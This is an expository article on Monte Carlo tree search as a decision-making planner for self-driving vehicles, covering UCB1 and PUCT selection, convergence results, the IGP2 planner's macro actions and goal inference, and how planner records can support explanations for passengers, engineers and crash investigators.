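# Monte Carlo tree search as a planner for autonomous vehicles, and whether its decisions can be explained

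## Driving decisions and what counts as explaining them

Monte Carlo tree search is a planning method in which a computer simulates many possible futures, keeps statistics on how each turned out, and chooses the action that did best. Some self-driving systems, most of them experimental, use it to decide when to change lanes, merge or give way. The search produces a record of the simulated futures, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to use that record to answer people who ask why a vehicle acted as it did. Judging those answers requires knowing where in the software the decision is made and being clear about what counts as an explanation.

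### From sensors to steering

The classical self-driving system is a chain of separate programs, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in order. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect raw data, and a localisation program combines the data with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception detects nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path for the self-driving vehicle, usually called the ego vehicle, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

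Planning has a higher and a lower level. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) separates decision-making, which picks an action such as a lane change or a stop, from motion planning, which works out a path the vehicle can physically follow. SAE, the engineering society whose levels of automation most of the industry uses, has matching terms for the driver's job. Its summary of those levels, *automated driving*, classes choosing a destination as strategic, deciding when to change lanes, turn or signal as tactical, and steering, braking and accelerating as operational. Merging and giving way are also tactical. The system makes tactical decisions after it forecasts what other drivers will do and before it moves the steering wheel.

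Not every vehicle has such a place in its software. Nebot and Berrio Perez date a decisive shift in the industry to 2024 and 2025, when companies began to replace the chain with "end-to-end" neural networks that learn the whole task from recorded driving. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, put a single network between the camera images and the vehicle's controls. One motive was that engineers could never write rules for every rare situation. Another was the joints between the programs: a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner downstream cannot use, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. (The same survey warns that people now use "end-to-end" loosely, and that many systems with that label keep a good deal of internal structure.)

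An important advantage of the chain is that engineers can debug its parts one at a time and see the tactical decision as a separate, named output, such as "change left". The best-developed work on explaining tree search in traffic concerns a modular planner of this kind. The industry has been moving away from modular designs, which limits how widely the results apply.

### A lane change

The planner is part of a research system called IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning). Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues (2022) built an explanation generator called XAVI on top of it. Their description of IGP2 in *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* provides most of the terms a reader needs.

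A vehicle's *state* is its position, heading, velocity and acceleration at one moment. The *joint state* is the same information for every vehicle nearby. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states, one for each time step. An *action* is one of the options the planner chooses between. At the lowest level, an action could be a setting of the steering and the accelerator, but IGP2 plans with macro actions, which combine simpler manoeuvres. Its macro actions are Continue, Change-left, Change-right, Exit and Stop. Exit-right, for instance, means following the lane to the junction, giving way and then turning.

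The *reward* is the score that a trajectory earns. IGP2 computes it as a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_{c} w_c \, r_c$$

where each $r_c$ is one reward component and $w_c$ is the weight that the designers gave it. The components include the time taken to reach the goal, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes, which a passenger feels as a lurch), angular acceleration, curvature and collision. Some of them exclude each other. A simulated drive that ends in a crash gets the collision penalty and nothing else.

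The ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane, and its goal is the far end of the road. A car in the left lane cuts in front of it and begins to slow down. This would be odd if the driver meant to go straight on, so the system infers that the car is probably going to turn right at the junction ahead. The ego vehicle moves to the left lane and carries on, a plan that IGP2 represents as Change-left followed by Continue. A passenger asks, "Why did you change lanes instead of driving straight?"

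To illustrate the planner's choice with invented numbers, suppose that each second of travel subtracts one point from the reward and each unit of angular acceleration subtracts two. Staying behind the slowing car takes 30 seconds with no angular acceleration, for a reward of −30. Changing lanes takes 24 seconds with one unit of angular acceleration, for a reward of −26. The lane change scores four points higher because it gains six on time and loses two on comfort. In the real system, neither total is certain in advance because nobody knows what the other car will do, so the planner simulates many futures instead of comparing two.

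### What would count as an answer

One response to the passenger would be to show them the planner's internal calculations. IGP2 is *interpretable* in that its internal quantities represent things a person can name, such as a lane change or a time to goal, and an engineer can look them up directly. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) use the word only for techniques transparent enough for their intended audience to understand, and they say this audience is mostly developers. They do not expect laypeople to get much from an interpretable model quickly or easily. The XAVI paper concedes that interpreting IGP2 also takes expert knowledge.

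The explanation therefore comes from a second program, XAVI, which waits until the planner has finished, goes over what it did, and composes a sentence. This makes XAVI's output a *post-hoc explanation*, one that a separate process builds after the decision. An interpretable planner gives the explainer good material but doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, because the explainer can still select from that material badly or leave out the part that mattered.

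An explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually determined the decision (the XAVI paper calls this soundness), and *intelligible*, meaning that the person who asked can follow it. An answer can have either property without the other. A printout of every simulated drive would be faithful but useless to a passenger. "To get there sooner" is easy to follow, but whether it is faithful depends on the case. Gyevnar and colleagues reran the lane-change scene ten times with slightly different starting positions and speeds. They found that going straight would usually have made the ego vehicle slower, but that when the two cars started close together it could have led to a collision. In a run of the second kind, "to get there sooner" would leave out the main reason, and a passenger could not tell this from the sentence alone.

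Answers also differ in the kind of question they address. Omeiza and colleagues sort the questions into "what are you doing?", "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?". Only the first can be answered without giving causes, with a plain report such as "I moved to the left lane." People often offer such a report as though it were an explanation. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, give the example of saying that a car stopped because it ground to a halt.

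The passenger is asking a *contrastive* question, about why the vehicle acted as it did instead of driving straight. Most philosophers who have written on the matter hold that all why-questions are contrastive, even when the speaker leaves the alternative out. Leaving it out makes the question harder to answer, because "Why did you change lanes?" might mean "instead of staying put", "instead of braking" or "instead of waiting until after the junction", and each of those has a different answer.

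XAVI's answer to the full question is roughly that if the ego vehicle had gone straight, it would probably have reached its goal more slowly, because the car in front is probably changing to the right lane and then turning off. The first half of that answer is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. It's more useful to use "contrastive" to describe the question an answer fits and "counterfactual" to describe a kind of claim the answer may contain, though some authors treat the two words as synonyms.

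A counterfactual can change either the circumstances or the action. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a car that stops for pedestrians. Changing the circumstances gives "if the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped", while changing the action gives "if the car had not stopped, it would have run them over". Only the second hints at the purpose of stopping. In the lane-change scene, the pair would be "if that car had kept its speed, we would have stayed in our lane" and "if we had stayed in our lane, we would have arrived later". A planner that simulates its own options has already tried the second kind, but the first requires simulating different traffic.

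An explanation can give a decision's purpose (*teleological*) or its mechanism (*mechanistic*). *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, another explanation generator for IGP2, and demonstrates it on nearly the same scene. When asked why the car changed lanes, CEMA produces "To decrease the time to reach the goal." When asked why changing lanes was faster, it produces "Because the other vehicle is slower than us and is decelerating." The first answer, which is teleological, draws on the reward components, so in the invented numbers above it would come from the six points gained on time, while the mechanistic second answer draws on what the other vehicles did.

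A purpose and a mechanism each explain little without the other. A purpose such as saving time applies to almost every lane change, so it doesn't show what was special about this one. The slowing car does, but it explains the manoeuvre only to someone who already assumes the ego vehicle was trying to get somewhere promptly. XAVI's single sentence contains both, with the purpose in "more slowly" and the mechanism after "because". Ordinary people rated purpose-based explanations of driving above counterfactual ones, though the counterfactuals in that experiment were ones that changed the circumstances.

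### Who is asking

Engineers have no agreed specification for an explainable vehicle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) reports that no detailed, easily reusable definition exists for autonomous systems in general, and concludes that designers have to ask the people concerned what they need to know. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes end-users, domain experts, technicians, regulators, lawyers and investigators among them. For driving, Omeiza and colleagues reduce the list to three groups: end-users; developers and technicians; and regulators, insurers and accident investigators. A passenger, an engineer and a crash investigator can stand for these groups.

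The passenger wants a short answer soon after the lane change, in words that need no technical background. One purpose and one cause are usually enough. Omeiza and colleagues link such explanations to trust, and specify that the aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the vehicle can do. By that standard, an explanation fails if it makes passengers more confident than the vehicle's abilities justify, even if they like it.

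An engineer who asks the same question probably suspects a fault. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, observe that a simple explanation may satisfy a lay user, whereas an engineer needs enough detail to debug the system. If the lane change was a mistake, the perception system may have misjudged the other car's speed, the prediction system may have overestimated the probability that it would turn off, or the designers may have set the weight on travel time too high. "To get there sooner" is compatible with all three faults, so it doesn't help the engineer identify the cause. The engineer will accept an explanation that is hard to read, as long as it is faithful to how the system made the decision and includes the numbers involved.

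An investigator arrives after the event and may have no one to ask. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone and there are no witnesses. A partly similar collision has since happened. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary page, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), reports that on January 23, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle struck a nine-year-old who was crossing a street in a school zone in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that eleven days earlier another Waymo vehicle drove past a school bus that was loading students in Austin, one of several such incidents the board has been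 following. Passing a stopped bus is a tactical decision in the sense above, and "why did it do that instead of waiting?" is a contrastive question, whatever planner the vehicle uses.

Regulators have begun to ensure that investigators at least have data. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require vehicles to store safety-relevant data for oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what such a ​system should record and compared it to an aircraft's black box. An ordinary crash recorder typically saves data only when the impact is hard enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian may not be recorded. The new recorder would log whether the automated system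 was in control, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and whether it detected a collision or a severe fault. It would also save more detailed measurements around these events, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, which also appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*.

From these events and measurements, an investigator can establish who was driving and what the vehicle did, and can compare its behaviour with what it ought to have done. But they don't include the other manoeuvres the planner considered or how it scored them, which are needed to answer a contrastive question. A planner built on tree search produces a list of these manoeuvres and scores as part of making each decision.

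## How Monte Carlo tree search chooses an action

Monte Carlo tree search began in the game of Go. Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an expert-written formula, but in 2006 nobody had a formula good enough for Go. Some programmers had tried playing random games from a position to the end and averaging the results. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom (2006) stored those random games in a growing tree and sent more of them through the moves that had done well so far. His program, Crazy Stone, won a computer tournament on the small 9×9 board, although he thought luck had probably played a large part because there were only six rounds. In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced a rule for dividing the random games among moves in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, and many later programs adopted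 it. They named their version UCT, for "UCB applied to trees".

### The four steps

The search keeps a tree whose top node, the root, represents the present situation. Each branch represents an action, and the node below it represents the situation that follows. For every action at every node, the search stores a visit count $n$, the number of simulations that have taken the action there, and an action value $Q$, the average reward of those simulations. Each new simulation has four steps.

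*Selection* starts at the root and moves down the tree, picking an action at each node by a fixed rule, until it reaches a node with an untried action. *Expansion* takes an untried action and adds a node for the situation it leads to. *Simulation* continues from the new node to an end point by some quick method, such as random moves in a game or holding a steady speed on a road. Another common name for this step is *rollout*, which is less confusing because the whole run from root to end point is also called a simulation. *Backing-up* then uses the run's reward to update the two numbers stored for every action on the path.

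```
function PLAN(present situation):
    root ← node for the present situation
    repeat until time runs out:
        node ← root
        path ← empty list

        # 1. Selection
        while node is not an end point and has no untried action:
            a ← action with the highest selection score at node
            add (node, a) to path
            node ← node for the situation that follows a

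        # 2. Expansion
        if node is not an end point:
            a ← an untried action at node
            add (node, a) to path
            node ← new node for the situation that follows a

        # 3. Simulation (rollout)
        continue from node to an end point by a quick method
        r ← reward of the whole run

        # 4. Backing-up
        for each (m, a) in path:
            N(m)   ← N(m) + 1
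            n(m,a) ← n(m,a) + 1
            Q(m,a) ← Q(m,a) + (r − Q(m,a)) / n(m,a)

    return the root action with the highest Q   # or the highest n
```

The last line of the loop computes a running average. The tree grows by at most one node per simulation, so after 20 simulations it has no more than 21 nodes. The search records most of what happened in the rollouts only through its effect on the running averages.

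Designers have to decide how much knowledge and randomness to build into the rollout. Chaslot's thesis, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, which deals mostly with Go, explains that more knowledge makes each simulated game more realistic but also slower, so the search gets through fewer of them. Too much randomness makes the games unrealistic, but with too little, almost every run from a position goes the same way, which biases the games. A rollout method that wins more games when it plays on its own can also make the full search play worse.

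### Which action to try next

The selection rule comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and every coin that goes into the machine with the best record so far is a coin that could have revealed more about the others. UCB1 is a rule for this problem, and Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it separately at every node of the tree, with actions in the place of machines. It gives each action the score

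$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

and the search follows the action with the highest score.

$Q$ is the average reward the action has earned so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of simulations that have passed through the node. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly when the search tries other actions, because $N$ increases while $n$ stays the same. An action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action at least once.

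The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts. Standard UCB1 uses $c = \sqrt{2}$ and assumes rewards between 0 and 1. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound" because, if the rewards were independent draws from a fixed distribution, an action's true average would exceed its score with probability at most $1/N^4$. Rewards on another scale, like the −30 and −26 in the earlier lane-change illustration, need rescaling or a different $c$. If typical rewards differed by hundreds of points, a bonus of about 1 would hardly matter, and the search would keep returning to the action with the best first try.

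This example works through one step with invented numbers. The ego vehicle can choose between Change-left, Continue and Exit-right. The planner has run 20 simulations, so $\ln N \approx 3.00$. The example uses $c = \sqrt{2}$.

| Action | Value $Q$ | Visits $n$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-left | 0.60 | 8 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| Continue | 0.55 | 8 | 0.87 | 1.42 |
| Exit-right | 0.30 | 4 | 1.22 | 1.52 |

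The next simulation tries Exit-right, which has the lowest value of the three. Suppose it earns a reward of 0.20. The value of Exit-right drops from 0.30 to 0.28, its visit count rises to 5, and its score falls to 1.38. The other two scores barely change, so simulation 22 tries Change-left.

A visit to an action therefore doesn't show that the planner prefers it. In simulation 21, the planner tried the exit because it had the least information about that action, so a log of the simulation isn't evidence that it was inclined to leave the road. Kocsis and Szepesvári show that under UCB1 the visit count of even the worst action keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of visits.

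It's debatable whether a planner should spend its simulations this way. Simulating a bad action loses only computing time, whereas a gambler loses money on every bad pull. Coulom observed that searching bad moves does no harm if the search finally selects a good one. Domshlak and Feldman went further in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, arguing that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for making decisions online. But in Coulom's view, only at the root is the final decision all that matters. Further down, the search also needs an accurate value for each node, so it should concentrate on the better moves, which determine that value.

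### Averaging or maximising

Suppose the three actions in the example belonged to a node some way down the tree. The node's value could be the average over all 20 simulations, which is 0.52, or the value of its best action, which is 0.60. There is a good argument for using the maximum, because a vehicle that reached this node would choose the best action available, so the four poor results from the exit shouldn't lower the node's value.

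After only a few simulations, however, the action with the highest value may just be the luckiest. Coulom measured this effect on 1,500 Go positions by comparing early estimates with the value after twice as many simulations. With 128 simulations, averaging underestimated the value by about 3 points of Go score, and maximising overestimated it by 37. The typical error of maximising did not fall below that of averaging until somewhere between 33,000 and 66,000 simulations. A 9×9 board has up to 81 legal moves, so 128 simulations try each of them once or twice. With only a handful of driving actions, the error from lucky results should be smaller, but maximising would still tend to overestimate. According to Chaslot, the vast majority of Go programs have used the plain average since 2007, and the pseudocode above does too.

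There are compromises. Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses

$$V = \left(\sum_a \frac{n(a)}{N}\, Q(a)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where $V$ is the value of the node and $p$ works like a dial. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average, 0.52 in the example. At $p = 10$ it gives 0.57, and as $p$ grows further it approaches the maximum.

Both methods ignore how widely an action's rewards vary. An action that earns 0.60 every time has the same average reward as one that earns 0.75 four times out of five and 0 the fifth time, even if the 0 is a crash. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost $\mathbb{E}[z]$ with $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta z}]$, which is close to the average when $\beta$ is small and gives more weight to the worst outcomes as $\beta$ rises. In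 an ordinary search, designers have to get the same caution by making the collision penalty large enough.

### The final choice

When time runs out, the search chooses one action at the root. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version returns the action with the highest value, while Chaslot's standard version returns the one with the most visits. Neither rule uses the exploration bonus. After the 20 simulations in the example, Change-left has the highest value but is tied with Continue at 8 visits each. Two simulations later, Change-left leads with 9 visits.

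A single visit, as with Exit-right, is little evidence of an action's merits. Over a long search, however, the bonuses even out and most simulations go to actions with high values, so visit counts come to reflect quality. The most-visited action is therefore usually the one with the highest value. The two can differ when an action with few visits has a high value only because of a few lucky simulations, or when late simulations expose a flaw in the most-visited action, lowering its value but not its visit count.

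Chaslot compared the rules for choosing an action in his Go program, Mango. He found no significant difference between them when the program ran many simulations, but choosing the action with the highest value was significantly weaker when it had less than about a second to search. This favours choosing the most-visited action when a planner has little time, as far as evidence from Go carries over to driving. Another option is to keep searching until one action has both the highest value and the most visits, but a vehicle may not have the time.

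The search can stop at any moment because each simulation updates the root as soon as it ends. Coulom calls such a search *anytime* and contrasts it with an earlier Go program that deepened its search in stages and had new information only at the end of each stage. This is useful for a vehicle that must act by a deadline, but it only means that an answer is available. After three simulations in the example, that answer would rest on one simulated drive per action.

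### Letting a neural network steer the search

UCB1 treats all untried actions alike. A human driver doesn't, and neither does a neural network that has learned from many earlier decisions. Such a network can look at a situation and give each action a probability, known as a *prior*, before the search has simulated anything. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human Go players, and its successors put the prior into the selection rule. In the form that Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, write down, the score is

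$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $P$ is the action's prior and the other letters mean what they did in UCB1. This rule is PUCT. Its ancestor is a bandit rule from Rosin (2010), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, who studied a gambler with a tip about which machines are likely to pay. The tip may be wrong, so the gambler still has to test it.

If the network gives Change-left a prior of 0.5, Continue 0.4 and Exit-right 0.1, the scores after the same 20 simulations, with $c = 1$, are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.39. The next simulation goes to Change-left, whereas UCB1 would have chosen Exit-right. This saves a simulation if the network is right, and can save many over a whole search, but if Exit-right is the best action, the search will take longer to discover this. Visit counts also become harder to interpret, since an action can collect visits because its simulations went well or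 because the network gave it a high prior.

Networks can also replace the rollout. The search then stops at the new node and backs up the network's estimate of that node's value, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for MuZero, a later DeepMind system.

### Actions on a continuous scale

All of this assumes that the list of actions is short enough to try each one. Steering angle and acceleration vary continuously, so a search that had to try every possible value before repeating any would never repeat one.

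*Progressive widening* starts with a few actions and adds more as visits increase. A common version allows about $kN^{\alpha}$ actions at a node with $N$ visits, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the node is allowed 2 actions after 4 visits and 10 after 100. *Progressive Strategies for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Chaslot, Winands and colleagues, applies a similar idea to long lists of separate moves, shortening the list at first and then gradually restoring it. Dam argues that widening often works poorly when the search has to look far ahead or explore a great deal. He builds instead on a method that repeatedly splits the range of actions in half and searches more finely in the halves that look promising.

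A driving planner can also avoid the problem by fixing a short list of actions in advance. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration, and IGP2 uses its macro actions.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers decision problems with a fixed number of steps, a finite set of actions and rewards between 0 and 1. As the number of simulations $n$ grows, the expected error in the estimated value of the root shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln n)/n$, up to a constant, and the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero. The argument starts at the bottom of the tree, where UCB1 chooses the best action more and more often but keeps trying the others, so the average reward approaches the value of the best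 action. The nodes one level up then receive increasingly accurate values, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the proof incomplete because of this drift. The proof needed a kind of independence that the rewards at a node lack, since they depend on choices further down the tree that change as the search learns. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a modified search whose bonus is proportional to $N^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$ and so grows faster with $N$ than the logarithmic one. PUCT's $\sqrt{N}$ began as a heuristic, but they note that it resembles the bonus their theory supports. Their bound on the error has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving it takes four times as many. The other is a fraction of the error in the estimates at the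 bottom of the tree, and further simulations at the same depth don't remove it.

Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the result to actions with random outcomes, assuming that the probabilities stay fixed. They warn that this assumption may not hold in settings that involve people. A more basic limit is that the search converges on the best action in its simulated world, so if the simulated drivers don't behave like real ones, running more simulations won't correct the mismatch.

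A planner that runs a few dozen simulations gets almost nothing from the theorem. Kocsis and Szepesvári's bound on the probability of a wrong choice after $t$ simulations is

$$C\,t^{-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between the best action and the runner-up, and $C$ and $\rho$ are positive constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. If the gap is 0.05 and $\rho$ is 1, the exponent is about one millionth, and halving the bound would take about a million successive doublings of the number of simulations. Actual searches improve far faster than that. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's own tests on artificial games, the number of simulations needed to find the right move grew roughly like $B^{D/2}$, for $B$ moves per position and a depth of $D$. With eight moves and a depth of eight that is about 4,000, compared with nearly 17 million paths through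 the full tree. Even so, it is a lot more than a few dozen.

Ordinary statistics is a better guide for such small numbers. If the rewards of single simulations in the example have a standard deviation of 0.3 and we treat them as independent, which is only roughly true, the standard error is about 0.11 for the average of 8 simulations and about 0.15 for the difference between two such averages. Change-left's lead of 0.05 over Continue could therefore easily be due to chance. For that lead to be twice its standard error, each action would need nearly 300 simulations.

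Some trees are much worse than this. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a chain in which the search can leave at any step for a reward that gets slightly smaller the longer it waits, while staying to the very end earns the most of all. Everything the search learns along the way tells it to leave early. Orseau and Munos extended the analysis to PUCT with a network that has no preference between the two actions. For a chain of 20 steps and $c\,P = 2$, their formula gives a minimum of $2^{256}$ simulations, or about $10^{77}$, before the search first reaches the end. Checking every path in a tree of that depth would take about a million. (They print a still larger figure for this case, $2^{2048}$, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

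Such results describe the worst case. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that they don't explain why UCT does so well at Go with limited simulations. A planner with a few macro actions also searches a much shallower tree, where any such trap is shorter. But similar traps do occur in traffic. Braking to let a car pass and then moving into the gap behind it loses time at first and is rewarded only at the end, so a search with few simulations may give up on it too early.

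## How the search is adapted to road traffic

The rules of Go fix the legal moves, the order of play, the end of the game and the winner. Traffic laws are less complete, so the designers of a driving planner have to choose for themselves a set of actions, a way of predicting other road users, a reward, a horizon (how far ahead each simulation runs) and a time budget.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple design. The ego vehicle can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and it can keep its lane or change to either side. The search plans a few steps of fixed length and finishes each simulation with random changes of speed. The planner receives a perfect forecast of what every other vehicle will do. It minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. This cost includes the square of the jerk and a penalty for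 not yet having cleared the junction or reached the exit. The planner also adds a safety cost of $1/d$ when the distance $d$ to another vehicle is within a threshold, and an infinite cost for a collision.

The infinite penalty for a crash makes sense only because the forecast is perfect. If the forecast of other drivers' behavior is uncertain, almost any action leads to a crash in some possible future, and one infinite penalty makes the action's average penalty infinite. A planner that samples many futures therefore needs a finite penalty, and its designers have to decide how much delay they would accept to avoid a given chance of a crash.

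Wen and colleagues also varied how many simulations the search could run. In an unprotected left turn, where the ego vehicle has to find a gap in moving traffic, it crashed in 17.33% of trials with 1,000 simulations and in 4.33% with 3,000. On a motorway exit, the crash rate was 0.33% regardless of the number of simulations. The forecast was perfect, so forecasting errors can't explain the crashes. Where a safe sequence of actions existed, the search hadn't found it in time. Running more simulations can help, as can making each action bigger, which leaves fewer sequences to try.

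### Macro actions in IGP2

IGP2, the planner in the lane-change example, uses the second approach and runs only 30 simulations per decision. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues developed it at the British company Five AI and the University of Edinburgh, and described it in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020).

The macro actions are built from seven manoeuvres: following the lane, changing lanes to the left or right, turning left or right, giving way, and stopping. Each manoeuvre has a condition for starting and another for ending. For example, a lane change to the left can start only if there is a lane on that side going the same way, and it ends when the vehicle is in the new lane and pointing along it. The macro actions take their details, such as where to stop following the lane, from the map.

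| Macro action | Available when | Manoeuvres, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Always | Follow the lane to the end of the visible road |
| Continue to next exit | The vehicle is in a roundabout, but not in its outer lane | Follow the lane to the next exit |
| Change left / right | There is a lane on that side | Follow the lane until the target lane is clear, then change |
| Exit left / right | The current lane has an exit ahead in that direction | Follow the lane to the exit, give way, turn |
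| Stop | There is a stopping goal ahead in the lane | Follow the lane until close to the stopping point, then stop |

The lane-change scene has three options at each of five steps, which gives 243 possible sequences. If a planner chose among 15 accelerations twice a second, there would be nearly 600 billion possible sequences in the first five seconds.

Choosing among predefined manoeuvres makes the search coarse. Each manoeuvre comes with its own path and target speeds, and an optimiser then smooths the speeds so that the vehicle never has to accelerate harder than it can. The search can therefore compare changing lanes with staying in lane, but not a gentle lane change with a brisk one.

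### Inferring where other drivers are going

A macro action can last many seconds, so the planner needs equally long forecasts of the other vehicles. A driver's goal, such as taking the next exit, predicts where the car will be in ten seconds much better than its current maneuver, such as a lane change.

IGP2 infers a driver's goal by *inverse planning*. It looks for a goal that would make the observed driving sensible, rather than starting from a goal and working out how to drive there. The method assumes that every driver is heading for one of a few possible goals, and that drivers choose reasonably good routes built from the same macro actions as the ego vehicle's.

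A simple rule first lists the possible goals, which are mostly the visible ends of the road ahead and of the roads that connect to it. For each goal, the planner uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to find the quickest plan twice over. The first plan starts from where the vehicle first came into view, and its reward is $\hat r$. The second keeps everything the driver has actually done so far and finds the best way to finish from there, for a reward of $\bar r$. The likelihood of the observed driving, given that goal, is

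$$L = \exp\big(\beta(\bar r - \hat r)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that Albrecht and colleagues set to 1. If the driver has done just what someone with that goal would do, the two rewards are equal and $L$ is 1. The more reward the driver has thrown away, relative to that goal, the smaller $L$ becomes. Multiplying each likelihood by the goal's prior probability, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the probability of each goal.

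In this example, the car that cuts in front of the ego vehicle and slows down has two possible goals with equal priors. The rewards are invented.

| Goal | $\hat r$ | $\bar r$ | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right at the junction | −13.0 | −13.2 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Go straight on | −10.0 | −12.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Going straight on scores better in both columns, yet the planner rates the turn as six times as likely because it compares each drive only with the best drive *to the same goal*. A driver who wanted to turn right would have lost almost nothing by changing lanes and braking, whereas one going straight on would have lost two points.

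The constant $\beta$ sets how closely the planner's model assumes people follow the best plan. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the turn drops to 0.71, and with $\beta = 5$ it exceeds 0.999. Since $\beta$ multiplies a difference in rewards, its effect depends on their scale, and doubling every weight in the reward would make the planner's estimates of other people's goals more confident.

A driver can often reach a goal in more than one sensible way, so IGP2 keeps up to two trajectories per goal and gives each a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If one trajectory's reward is one point higher than the other's, its probability is 0.73.

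The inference can go wrong when a driver is reacting to something the planner can't see. A car that brakes for a pedestrian behind a parked van looks much like a car about to turn. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to IGP2, addresses this problem of hidden obstacles and vehicles. The original method works better when the missing information is part of the observed car's own path. In two of their test scenes, Albrecht and colleagues deleted the whole lane change from the record and used A* to fill the gap with the most plausible route. The planner still recognised the right goal.

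### The search

At the start of each of the 30 simulations, the planner randomly draws a current manoeuvre, then a goal, then a trajectory for every other vehicle, using the probabilities it has just computed. It holds these choices fixed until the simulation ends. In the example, the car in front would turn right in about 26 of the simulations and go straight on in about four.

The planner then uses UCB1 to choose a macro action for the ego vehicle and simulates it until it finishes, while the other vehicles follow their sampled trajectories. A cruise-control model governs every vehicle's speed, so the others can brake to keep their distance, but they don't change their plans in response to the ego vehicle. When the macro action ends, the planner chooses another, up to a depth of five. It doesn't run a separate rollout with random moves.

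A simulation can end in three ways. If the ego vehicle reaches its goal, the reward is the weighted sum of reward components for the whole drive. If the vehicle collides, or the simulation runs out of depth before the vehicle reaches the goal, the reward is −1. On the scale of the invented rewards above, a crash at −1 would be the best result, so the real weights have to keep completed drives above −1. Because both failures get the same score, the search does not favor avoiding a crash when it compares plans that never reach the goal.

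To back up the result, IGP2 uses neither the plain average nor the plain maximum, but a running average of maxima:

$$Q(q,\mu) \leftarrow Q(q,\mu) + \frac{1}{\delta}\Big[\max_{\mu'} Q(q',\mu') - Q(q,\mu)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the macro action that the search took at node $q$, $\delta$ is the number of times the search has taken $\mu$ at $q$, and $q'$ is the node that follows. For the last macro action of the simulation, the reward replaces the maximum. After all 30 simulations, the vehicle begins the macro action with the highest value at the root, and a second later it plans again from scratch.

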